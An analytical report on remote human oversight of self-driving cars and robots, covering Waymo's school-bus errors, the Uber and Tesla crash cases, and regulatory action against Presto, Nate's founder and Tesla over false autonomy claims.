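But a wrong "No" could kill a child, while a wrong "Yes" only makes the car wait until the bus leaves. The software should therefore require much stronger evidence before acting on a "No" than on a "Yes".

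How much one answer is worth depends on how likely an active school bus was beforehand. Suppose, for illustration, that agents get 2% of these questions wrong in either direction. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, a "No" changes the odds as follows:

odds after = odds before × 0.02 / 0.98

If the software had put the chance of an active school bus at 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, the remote worker's "No" would have cut the odds to about 0.18 to 1, which is still a 16% chance.

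| Chance of an active school bus before asking | After one "No" | After a second, independent "No" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 0.04% |
| 90% | 16% | 0.4% |
| 99% | 67% | 4% |

So even a very accurate agent can leave a car with far too high a risk of passing an active bus. Asking a second agent would add little work, because cars meet stopped school buses much less often than they meet ordinary obstacles. The real benefit would be smaller than in the table, since two people looking at the same blocked view can easily make the same mistake.

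Waymo could also ask the agent to mark the folded stop arm on the picture, which would require the agent to find it first. Or the car could wait until its cameras showed the bus driving away, and call a person only if the bus was still there after several minutes.

On 3 December, before the agent's mistake in January, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo what criteria its software and remote staff used to decide that a car could proceed despite a stopped school bus. It also asked how the company changes the agents' screens. Waymo's answer was due on 20 January, eight days after the mistake.

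### The promise to reject bad advice

Waymo and the other six companies had assured Senator Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. His office said the NTSB's investigation casts doubt on this. The doubt is justified, because a Waymo car accepted a remote worker's wrong answer and drove illegally past children boarding a school bus.

The promise may still be true in the narrower sense that the software won't drive into something its sensors detect. Waymo similarly argues in its recall report that the cars could still detect people and avoid collisions while driving past buses. But in Austin, the software had little to check the agent's answer against.

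This protection is valuable, and none of the violations covered by the recall led to a collision. But drivers have to stop for school buses because children can step out from where neither a driver nor a sensor can see them. Eleven days after the Austin mistake, a Waymo car in California hit a child who had stepped out in almost exactly this way.

### The collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., an empty Waymo car was driving at 17 mph near an elementary school in Santa Monica. A nine-year-old girl got out of a car in a queue on the other side of the street and ran across, passing behind a large SUV. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the Waymo car braked but hit her, and she fell. She got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

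Waymo says the car had slowed to under 6 mph before it hit the child, which would have removed nearly nine-tenths of its kinetic energy. That is good evidence for the software's emergency braking, but the car still hit her when she came out from behind a vehicle, even though its sensors were working normally.

A remote agent in Novi called 911 after the collision, much as a bystander would, but could not have prevented it. The car had stopped in its lane almost immediately and, according to the NTSB, moved to the kerb only when the agent later directed it there. It stayed there until the police arrived. Koopman had argued that Cruise's taxi should likewise have waited for a person before moving after it hit the pedestrian in San Francisco.

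NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) covers whether the car was cautious enough before the impact and the response afterward. The speed limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. In NHTSA's summary, the girl ran from behind a double-parked SUV, whereas the NTSB, which used video, describes cars queuing at a stop sign. If the NTSB is right, the case for driving more slowly is stronger, because a queue outside a school at that hour is a fairly clear sign that children may be getting out.

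### Why distance doesn't explain the wrong answer

The agent who gave the wrong answer in Austin also worked in Novi, Michigan. Much of the argument in the Senate had been about Waymo's staff in the Philippines, but neither an overseas location nor a foreign driving licence can explain this mistake. One error is also not enough to show whether agents in Michigan are wrong more often than those in the Philippines.

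Network delay, usually a fraction of a second, is also an unlikely cause. The stop arms were out before the car sent the question and were still out when it drove past, so even a picture several seconds old should have shown them, unless something blocked the view.

Poor image quality is a more plausible explanation, but the NTSB hasn't published what the agent saw, which cameras they used or how long they took to answer. A still image could have caught the flashing lights between flashes. In its December letter, NHTSA asked for video of remote assistance in the earlier school bus incidents, so investigators may well have a recording of this one.

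### If the car had hit a child

If a child had been crossing to the bus when the Waymo car set off, the family's lawyer would have started with better evidence than in most cases: a recorded question and a one-word wrong answer.

A court would still need to see the agent's screen to decide whether the agent was negligent. If the screen clearly showed flashing lights, a reasonable agent would have answered "Yes". If passing cars hid the lights, a careful agent would have waited or tried another camera, assuming the screen offered those choices. The fact that human drivers passed the bus would be a poor excuse, since they were breaking the law too.

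Waymo would normally be vicariously liable if the agent was its employee. The family could also sue Waymo for its own negligence, which is probably the strongest claim. By 12 January, the company knew of at least 20 violations in Austin and had refused to keep its cars off the road at bus times. Koopman lists other precautions it could have taken, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using bus-tracking apps to avoid the buses. A jury that thought Waymo had knowingly disregarded the danger might add punitive damages.

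Waymo would reply that violations had become rarer after the update, and that its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers. The crash figure is a good reason to allow the cars on the road in general, but a weaker defence of letting them drive past school buses while the company was still trying to correct a known fault.

The lawyer could also argue that the question was defective. NHTSA's December letter defines the system under investigation to include software, hardware and data "on or off the vehicle", which would cover the agent's screen. Safer alternatives are easy to describe, such as a "can't tell" button, which would cost almost nothing. But product liability mainly applies to companies that sell or supply products, and Waymo keeps its cars and sells rides, so the lawyer might have to present the bad question as another example of Waymo's carelessness.

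Whether the agent or the question was more to blame would matter little to the family, because Waymo would probably pay in either case, but it would matter a great deal to the agent. School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) blames the person in its headline, although the NTSB has made no such determination. A moral crumple zone forms this way because the agent's mistake is easier to describe in a headline than the design of the question.

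The traffic offence is the simplest part of the case, because under Austin's ordinance the district sends the notice to the vehicle's registered owner. Waymo therefore gets it whether the software or an agent made the mistake. In an injury case, the violation would also help to prove negligence. By itself, it costs the company very little. In October 2025, the district was asking Waymo for $2,100 in unpaid fines, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. Koopman says a human driver with dozens of these violations would probably have lost their licence, and suggests a points system that would take a company's cars off the road after repeated offences.

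## Human supervisors in court: the Uber and Tesla crashes

No court had to decide how much blame belonged to the agent who gave the wrong answer in Austin, because the Waymo car hit nobody. Prosecutors and a jury have faced a similar question after two fatal crashes, but in both cases the human supervisor was behind the wheel. Rafaela Vasquez was the safety operator in an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. George McGee was driving his Tesla with Autopilot on when it killed a woman in Key Largo, Florida, in 2019.

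The supervisors in the Uber and Tesla crashes were each supposed to watch a machine that was doing most of the driving, and each was distracted by a phone. The cases matter for remote operators because they show how the law divides blame between a careless supervisor and the company that relied on one. Cruise's settlement with the woman its taxi dragged did involve a car with remote staff, but it did not decide who was at fault.

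### Six seconds in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Uber's modified Volvo SUV was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route. The software had been driving for 19 minutes. Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The table shows the last six seconds before the crash, using data from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

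| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Is looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Is looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, outside the car's path | Is looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other" and plans to steer around her | Is looking down |
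| 1.2 | Predicts a collision but holds off braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Is looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph and killed her. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

Whenever the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of where she had been. It therefore kept predicting that she would stay still or move along the next lane, while she was walking across the road. Uber had not programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. This was a serious omission, because Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and its operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers.

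Uber deliberately included the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay gave the software time to recheck the hazard or the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely, not just to make it less severe.

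When the software predicted the collision, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg. Police tests of the road surface imply that the car could have stopped in about 21 metres if it had braked at full force immediately. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but probably at low speed.

The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might also have saved her. Uber had switched it off during automated driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and their braking commands could conflict. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result, and its simulations assumed perfect sensors. But in a British research centre's track tests, a standard Volvo either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed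 greatly before hitting it.

### What Vasquez and Uber did wrong

Vasquez could also have prevented the crash. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She did so 23 times in the last three minutes. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet recorded no input from her. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond.

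The agency named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to deal with complacency, the tendency to watch an automated system less carefully when it rarely fails. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. The agency also cited Herzberg's choice of crossing place and Arizona's lax oversight of testing as contributing factors.

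Uber had made complacency more likely. Until autumn 2017, two people rode in each test car, one to watch the road and the other to record how the software behaved. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. A second person would probably have objected to the operator watching a television show.

A camera in the car filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule and dismissed nine of them. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's recordings. The Tempe centre had 254 operators and 16 supervisors, so each supervisor could have watched ten minutes of video per operator in less than three hours a week. If Vasquez behaved on other trips as she did on the trip that ended in the crash, a supervisor would almost certainly have caught her within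 those ten minutes.

Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, called the crash "predictable and avoidable" in a separate statement. That seems right, and it applies more to Uber than to Vasquez, because only Uber could see how all its operators behaved. The NTSB's order of causes is not a legal ruling, however, because the agency doesn't assign fault. Federal law also bars its reports from use in lawsuits for damages.

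### One person faced charges

Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme soon after the crash, according to Fortune (2019). The criminal case went first to Sheila Polk, the chief prosecutor of neighbouring Yavapai County, because the local prosecutors had worked with Uber. In a letter of 4 March 2019, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and returned the case to the local office so that it could consider other charges. She gave no reasons for clearing the company.

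Polk also doubted that the video of the collision showed the scene accurately and asked for an expert to work out what the person in the driver's seat should have seen. The NTSB largely answered that question in its report later that year. Its investigators visited the road at the same time of night and found that the streetlights lit Herzberg's path well enough for a driver to see her.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carries a prison sentence of at least a year, according to Scripps News. On 28 July 2023, more than five years after the crash, she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment. Newsday (2023) reports that the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her plea agreement allows the court to reclassify the offence as a misdemeanour afterwards.

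Polk's decision is hard to assess without her reasons. A prosecutor would probably have had to connect Herzberg's death to choices by particular managers at Uber, such as removing the second operator. Such a connection is much harder to prove than a supervisor's inattention, which Uber's camera had recorded.

### Was Vasquez a moral crumple zone?

A person with little control over a system can become its moral crumple zone, taking the blame when it fails. Elish (2019) points out in *Moral Crumple Zones* that this protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human, unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver.

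One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps that should have kept running, and early headlines blamed human error. But no instrument in the control room directly showed the cooling water level, and managers had ignored a recurring fault in the filters. The operators did make mistakes, so someone can be a moral crumple zone and still be partly to blame.

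Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians could not see the fault, and the public learned of the accidents only after investigators had spent months tracing them to the software. Few people blamed the technicians. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones are more likely to form right after a highly publicised accident, and when the machine did what its designers intended.

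The Tempe crash fits both conditions. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against Vasquez, its backup driver, were possible. News coverage shifted to her after the police released video of her looking down. The software withheld hard braking, as Uber had designed it to.

The concept fits Vasquez's control over the car less well. The software gave her almost no warning, but she had a wheel, a brake pedal, a clear view and enough time. Elish wrote before the NTSB's final report, when it was still uncertain whether Vasquez had been looking at her phone or at the car's tablet. If she had been using the tablet, as her job sometimes required, the concept would describe her position almost perfectly. But she was watching a show, which was her own choice and broke a rule she knew.

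Vasquez therefore deserved most of the blame she received, but Uber shared responsibility because it had her work alone, with almost no oversight, on a task that people are known to do badly. The NTSB criticised the company at length, and Uber paid Herzberg's family, but only Vasquez was convicted of a crime.

### The Key Largo crash

Elish saw the same danger in how Tesla described Autopilot. In 2015, Elon Musk said that the system was "almost to the point where you can take your hands off", but insisted that drivers remained responsible. Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed, but it is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to watch the road the whole time. McGee was supervising it in SAE International's strict sense of the word.

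On 25 April 2019, McGee dropped his phone while driving his Model S on Autopilot and bent down to look for it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, according to Electrek (2026). The impact pushed the Tahoe into two pedestrians, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. According to *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, Quimbee's case summary for law students, the car had detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and one of the pedestrians.

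McGee admitted that he had taken his eyes off the road. He settled with Angulo and with Benavides's family before the trial, which left Tesla as the only defendant.

The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot's design was defective and that Tesla had failed to warn drivers properly about its limits. Tesla had designed the steering feature mainly for motorways but let drivers use it on ordinary roads with junctions, and the system did too little to keep them watching the road. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, McGee had repeatedly triggered Autopilot's warnings for inattention. Judge Beth Bloom ruled in 2025 that a reasonable jury could find the design defective, and sent the main claims to trial.

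### A third of the blame

In August 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It valued the losses at about $129 million, making Tesla's share $42.6 million. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that $19.5 million of that share was for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million was for Angulo. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

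Tesla therefore owes nearly twice the total loss, although the jury found it only a third responsible. The jury's percentages split the compensation for the injury, but punitive damages depend on how badly the company itself behaved, so McGee's carelessness did little to reduce them. Before the trial, Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer, a quarter of the final award.

Tesla argued that McGee alone caused the crash. He was looking for his phone, and his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the car's speed. This is a strong argument about the last few seconds, because a driver who presses the accelerator without looking can cause the same crash in a car with no automation.

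The jury accepted most of that argument and assigned McGee 67% of the fault. Juries don't explain their verdicts, but a defective product can be one of several causes of an injury, so Tesla could be liable even if McGee was very careless. Drivers who trust a car to watch the road are also more likely to reach for a phone, and Tesla could foresee this. The car had also detected several of the things McGee missed, which made it harder to argue that a better design could not have helped.

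The injured people were also bystanders. Tesla had won an earlier trial over a fatal crash in which the driver had been drinking, according to Marquette University Law School. Blaming the driver is less persuasive when the person seeking compensation was standing beside the road and had never agreed to rely on Autopilot.

### The appeal

Tesla asked Judge Bloom to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the award. It argued that references to Musk's statements had misled the jury. She refused in a ruling made public on 20 February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal (2026). TechCrunch's *Tesla loses bid to overturn $243M Autopilot verdict* quotes her finding that Tesla's grounds were "virtually the same" as ones the court had already rejected.

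Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending and objects that the verdict would create a duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features". The objection is serious because courts often compare a design with what other manufacturers were selling. But uncommon features can still be practical. General Motors had been selling a system since 2017 that worked only on mapped motorways and used a camera to check whether the driver was looking at the road.

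Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive damages have no legal basis because the jury found McGee mainly responsible. That reasoning is weak, because a company can deserve punishment for its own conduct even if someone else contributed more to the crash. The foundation's other argument, that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to punish, is the relevant one because it concerns Tesla's own conduct.

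The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese summary of Electrek's reporting. The limit would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million if it were based on Tesla's $42.6 million share of the compensatory damages, but would not reduce them if it were based on the full $129 million.

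Florida's legislature could also change the rules for later cases. A bill to limit the liability of makers of driver-assistance systems failed in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor could reintroduce it.

### From one car to many

Under the reasoning in *Benavides*, a supervisor's mistake doesn't clear the company that designed the supervision. This is the part of the case that applies most clearly to remote operators, and it may apply more strongly to their employers than it did to Tesla. Tesla could only warn and restrict McGee, who was a customer, but a company that employs remote operators chooses their training, screens and shifts, and how many robots each looks after.

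Increasing the number of robots per operator resembles Uber's decision to remove the second person from its cars, because both save money by reducing the human attention each machine gets. A claimant's lawyer would ask what the company knew when it made the change. Uber had video that it seldom watched, while an operations centre usually has records of waiting times and staff workload. If those records showed for months that operators were overloaded, the company would find it hard to blame an operator who missed something.

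Employment also changes who pays. Tesla was not liable for McGee's two-thirds of the fault, because he was not working for it. If a Tesla employee had been supervising the car remotely with the same carelessness, vicarious liability would normally have made Tesla responsible for the full $129 million rather than a third of it, before punitive damages.

The case against Vasquez, however, depended on her having one car to watch. For someone monitoring 30 cars, looking away from any particular car would be part of the job. If they spent three seconds on each, they would return to a given car every 90 seconds, while the whole Tempe emergency lasted 5.6 seconds. Even an operator who happened to be watching the right car would have had to respond over a delayed connection. With a one-way latency of 150 milliseconds, Uber's alert would have reached a remote operator 50 milliseconds before the impact.

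Negligence would be harder to prove against a remote monitor, even one who was watching television, because the claimant would have to show that an attentive operator would have prevented the injury. The NTSB's two to four seconds would have made that fairly easy to show for Vasquez, but a remote monitor could plausibly reply that nobody in the same position could have acted in time. The press would still find the monitor easy to blame, so the term "moral crumple zone" may fit remote monitors better than it fits Vasquez.

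Remote drivers are in a position much closer to the Uber safety driver's, so a court could reasonably expect constant attention from them, with some allowance for latency. The Tempe and Key Largo cases offer little guidance on remote assistants, who are more likely to give a wrong answer, as in Austin, than to stop paying attention.

The failure-to-warn claim against Tesla would also be hard to apply to remote supervision. It concerned what a car buyer could learn from manuals, warnings and publicity, and California has separately taken action over Tesla's advertising. A trained remote operator relies instead on the employer's instructions. If those instructions overstated what the robot could do, an injured bystander would probably cite them as evidence of the company's negligence.

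Criminal charges against a remote operator who followed instructions also seem unlikely to succeed. Endangerment in Arizona requires recklessness, which means knowingly ignoring a serious risk. Vasquez was streaming a show when she was the only person there to watch the road. An operator who missed one robot while helping another would not have done anything comparable, even if the result was just as bad.

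## Government action against false claims of autonomy

Vasquez and Tesla were taken to court because people had died. A company can also face government action without a crash if it tells investors or buyers that software does work its staff actually do. Three American cases show how officials have dealt with such claims. The cases against the drive-through supplier Presto and the founder of the shopping app Nate concern software services, not robots, but they involve the same kind of hidden overseas workers. In the third, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) challenged the names Tesla gave its driver-assistance features.

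### Presto's order takers

Presto Automation sold restaurants Presto Voice, a system that took spoken orders at drive-throughs. Between October 2022 and May 2023, the company claimed in five filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that the system eliminated "human order taking".

The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), describes how the version built on Presto's own technology worked. Software turned the customer's speech into text and displayed it to a worker elsewhere, usually in the Philippines or India. The worker entered the order, and the software read a confirmation aloud to the customer. The system could not process any order without this worker. In June 2023, Presto began testing a better version at a few restaurants, where workers still entered about 70% of orders.

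This went well beyond remote assistance, because Presto's workers did the central part of the job every time.

Presto also told investors that its "non-intervention" rate was above 95%, but it counted only interventions by the restaurant's own staff. If a worker in the Philippines typed in the whole order and nobody at the restaurant helped, Presto recorded no intervention. Even by that definition, Presto reported in December 2023 that the average for its own technology was 85%, so restaurant staff were stepping in about three times as often as the earlier claim implied.

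Telexistence also counted its remote operators' work in its headline success rate, but its chief executive gave the operators' share separately. Presto did not give its investors such a breakdown at the time.

Before September 2022, every Presto Voice unit in commercial use ran on technology that Presto described as its own but that came from another company, Hi Auto. Presto claimed that these units, too, eliminated human order taking, although it didn't know in detail how much human help they needed. A robot company that buys its software from a supplier could easily make the same mistake of claiming autonomy without knowing how much the product relies on people.

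Presto's executives knew that investors might be misled. In January 2023, one objected that the company was quoting accuracy figures without disclosing that "AI is doing NONE of the work". Presto started correcting its filings that October, after learning of the SEC's investigation. In November, it disclosed that over 70% of orders needed a human agent, but this figure came from the few test sites and understated how much the company relied on people. In December, Presto explained that people handled every order at most of the other restaurants using Presto's own technology.

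The SEC ordered Presto not to break the same laws again, but did not fine it. *SEC Says Restaurant Tech Co. Misled Investors On AI Product* (Perera, 2025) calls this a "non-monetary settlement". The sanction was light, considering that investors had put about $65 million into two private offerings while Presto was making misleading statements.

The SEC did not fine Presto, taking into account its poor finances and its cooperation. Nasdaq had already suspended trading in Presto's shares, and a fine would have fallen partly on the shareholders Presto had misled. However, the order did not penalise any executive either. Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings.

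### The allegations against Nate's founder

Nate offered an app for buying from online shops with a single tap. The app's artificial intelligence supposedly chose the right size, filled in the address and paid. The company's founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $42 million from investors.

In April 2025, the SEC (2025) sued Saniger for fraud, and federal prosecutors charged him with securities fraud and wire fraud, each carrying a sentence of up to 20 years. Saniger has pleaded not guilty. The account of how the app really worked is therefore an allegation, whereas the Presto order contains official findings.

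According to the SEC's complaint, a prospective investor asked Saniger in February 2020 how often a human had to get involved. Saniger answered that automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, and more than 99% of the time for Nate's target customers. He attached conditions, such as assuming that Nate's users represented the whole world. The SEC alleges that people were placing virtually all orders by hand. In June 2021, the month Nate closed a funding round of about $34 million, an employee told Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero".

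*Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, reports that Nate used hundreds of contractors at a call centre in the Philippines, whom it called "purchasing assistants". From autumn 2021, Nate also used bots, simpler programs that could buy only from websites they had been trained on. The allegation that Nate had almost no automation therefore applies to the period before it used bots, when it raised most of its money.

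The SEC also alleges that engineers stood by during demonstrations to make sure test purchases went through, and that they had a "VIP" list of potential investors whose later orders workers could quickly complete by hand. An investor who tried the app would have received the goods without learning whether software or a worker had placed the order. Likewise, a video of a humanoid robot folding a shirt doesn't reveal remote control if the operator is out of shot.

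Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026), a survey by the law firm that investigated Cruise, describes a video from the truck maker Nikola that seemed to show a prototype driving along a road when it was rolling down a slope. In 2021, Nikola paid $125 million to settle an SEC case that included this video, without admitting or denying the findings.

Prosecutors say that Saniger protected a false automation figure by restricting access to Nate's automation data and telling staff it was a trade secret. The seven driverless-vehicle companies that answered Senator Markey also kept confidential how often their vehicles request human help, but they disclosed that people help the vehicles.

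MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges over AI claims* (2025) reports that a $250,000 bond allows Saniger to live in Spain while the case continues. In June 2026, Quinn Emanuel expected pretrial motions in September and a conference on 5 November. The firm calls this the first case over AI claims to head for trial instead of a settlement. No verdict is known. A trial could show how far conditions like Saniger's protect an executive who gives a misleading number.

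### Tesla's names in California

California's case against Tesla concerned drivers inside their own cars, not remote operators. From May 2021, Tesla's website advertised features called "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and described a system designed to make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". In November 2023, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of implying that its cars could drive themselves, or nearly so, although the driver had to supervise them throughout.

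An administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025 and concluded that both names were misleading and broke state law. The department adopted this conclusion on 16 December, as California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) announced.

The sentence about the driver's seat is easier to judge than the names, because it describes something the cars couldn't do. "Autopilot" could mean a system that someone has to watch, since an aircraft's autopilot also needs a pilot. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) reports that the ruling placed Tesla's names in "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". On that reasoning, a name with an accurate meaning is still unlawful if the company relies on buyers to take the misleading one.

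Tesla's main defence in its filing was that the DMV had known about "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving" since 2016, and had implicitly approved them by doing nothing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023). The delay makes the DMV look inconsistent, but a buyer misled by the name would not have known about the DMV's inaction. Tesla also argued that the case violated its right to free speech. That argument is weaker, because the US Constitution does not protect misleading advertising.

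After the DMV brought its case, Tesla changed "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". The DMV accepted that the added word made it clear that a driver had to supervise, so it demanded further changes only to "Autopilot".

The word "Supervised" is an improvement because it makes clear that drivers still have a job to do. But it doesn't indicate how often they will have to step in, and it fits poorly with "Full Self-Driving".

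The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. The DMV permanently put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla 60 days to act before the sales suspension would begin. Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. In February, nearly five years after the advertisements began, California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed that neither suspension would take effect.

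Tesla sued on 13 February 2026 to overturn the DMV's decision, arguing that the agency never proved that consumers were confused, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*. No ruling on the lawsuit is known. If Tesla wins on this argument, regulators may need surveys or testimony from buyers before they can act against a product name.

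Buyers have found it harder to act together. In October 2026, a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let thousands of Californians sue Tesla as a group over a statement on its website that cars sold since October 2016 had the hardware for full self-driving. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that the judges saw too many individual questions about what each buyer had read. They did not decide whether the statement was false, and the lawsuit continues. The buyers have asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

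Suing alone is seldom worthwhile for a customer who has paid a few thousand dollars for software. Regulators are therefore more important, especially since, unlike the plaintiffs in *Benavides*, they can act before anyone is hurt. Britain has gone further than California by creating specific criminal offences for misleading advertising about automated vehicles.

### The test for a robot company

The SEC did not need a special law on artificial intelligence to act against Presto and Saniger. For a robot company with hidden operators, the test would also be whether it made a specific false statement that mattered to investors or buyers.

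"Next-generation robot" is probably too vague to fail this test, but "works without human intervention" and a 97% success rate are specific enough to check. Even a true number can mislead if the company doesn't say what the number counts. Presto's non-intervention rate was misleading because it left out the workers who typed in the orders.

A statement is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Human help is material mainly because it costs money. If each intervention takes a minute, one worker could support at most 60 orders an hour when every order needs help, but 1,200 when only one in 20 does. An investor who believed the second number when the first was true would underestimate the labour needed by a factor of 20. A hidden operator also matters to someone buying a home humanoid, because a stranger can see into the house.

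Which law a company has broken depends partly on what it knew. The SEC needed to show only negligence for its main charge against Presto, so careless reporting was enough. One of the SEC's claims against Saniger requires knowledge or recklessness, and prosecutors must prove criminal intent beyond reasonable doubt. A robot company's finance team could therefore break the rule used against Presto by repeating an automation rate without asking whether it included work done by remote staff.

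Robot companies have made several statements that are specific enough to test. No public evidence shows that any of the statements below is false, but outsiders lack most of the figures needed to check them.

| Statement | What would contradict it | What the company has disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Starship's robots cross roads "without active human supervision" | Staff watch or steer during a large share of crossings | The number of crossings, but not how often staff step in |
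| 1X's NEO "works autonomously by default" | Operators do most chores in customers' homes | That an expert can guide the robot, but not how often |
| Coco 2 marks a shift to "full autonomy" | Pilots still guide the robots on most trips | Total deliveries, but no new staffing ratio |
| Waymo's agents advise the cars and do not drive them | An agent steers a car on an ordinary trip | An outside audit, and a 2 mph tool used only in training as of February 2026 |

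### Overstating human oversight

Presto and Saniger were accused of hiding human work to make a product look autonomous. A company can also mislead by exaggerating human oversight to make a robot look safe. For instance, it might tell a city that a person monitors every delivery robot, when one employee has a map of 200 robots and waits for alerts.

The same company could be tempted to exaggerate both its autonomy and its human supervision, because investors like to hear that a service needs few people, while regulators and nervous customers may prefer to hear that someone is watching. Presto's executives privately valued their workers for this reason. One wrote in 2022 that with humans involved, accuracy was "not a major concern".

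None of the three cases involves an exaggerated claim of human oversight. The earlier SEC cases that Quinn Emanuel describes are also about technology that did less than its makers claimed. Cruise was criminally penalized for a false crash report that left out what its car had done, not for overstating how closely staff watched the car.

Securities cases about exaggerated oversight will probably be rarer. Investors don't usually lose money because too few people watched a robot, unless there is an accident or a regulator steps in. Someone hurt by a poorly supervised robot can sue for negligence without proving that the company lied about the supervision. Claims of "monitoring", such as the one in Zoox's letter to Senator Markey, are also vague enough to be hard to disprove.

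The legal test should still work for specific claims. If a company told Ohio officials that each operator actively monitored no more than ten robots, staff rosters and login records could show whether that was true. The claim would matter to the officials because Ohio's law requires active control or monitoring.

The word "supervised" could itself become misleading on a robot. In a Tesla it means that the driver must watch the road, but on the side of a delivery robot it would suggest to pedestrians that somebody else was already watching, which might make them less careful around it.

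### When "autonomous" is a fair description

Companies can reasonably defend calling a machine "autonomous" when it sometimes gets human help. An airline pilot flies the plane even though air traffic controllers tell them where to go. Similarly, a Level 4 taxi still does the driving when it requests human advice about roadworks. If "autonomous" meant that no human ever helped, hardly any commercial robot would qualify, and the word would be useless for comparing them.

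Nate's founder allegedly used a version of this defence. After a news article questioned the app in 2022, he said that people completed purchases only in certain "edge cases", and that they also did some work on payment risk and on training the software. If that were true, there would be nothing wrong with the arrangement. The charges depend on the allegation that people normally completed the app's purchases.

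No fixed percentage separates occasional help from hidden labour. Telexistence's operators handled 2.9% of items, which fits "occasional" fairly well, but Presto's 70% does not. It also matters what the system can do without human help. The original Presto Voice could not complete any order alone, so calling it autonomous would have been wrong even if each worker had needed only a second.

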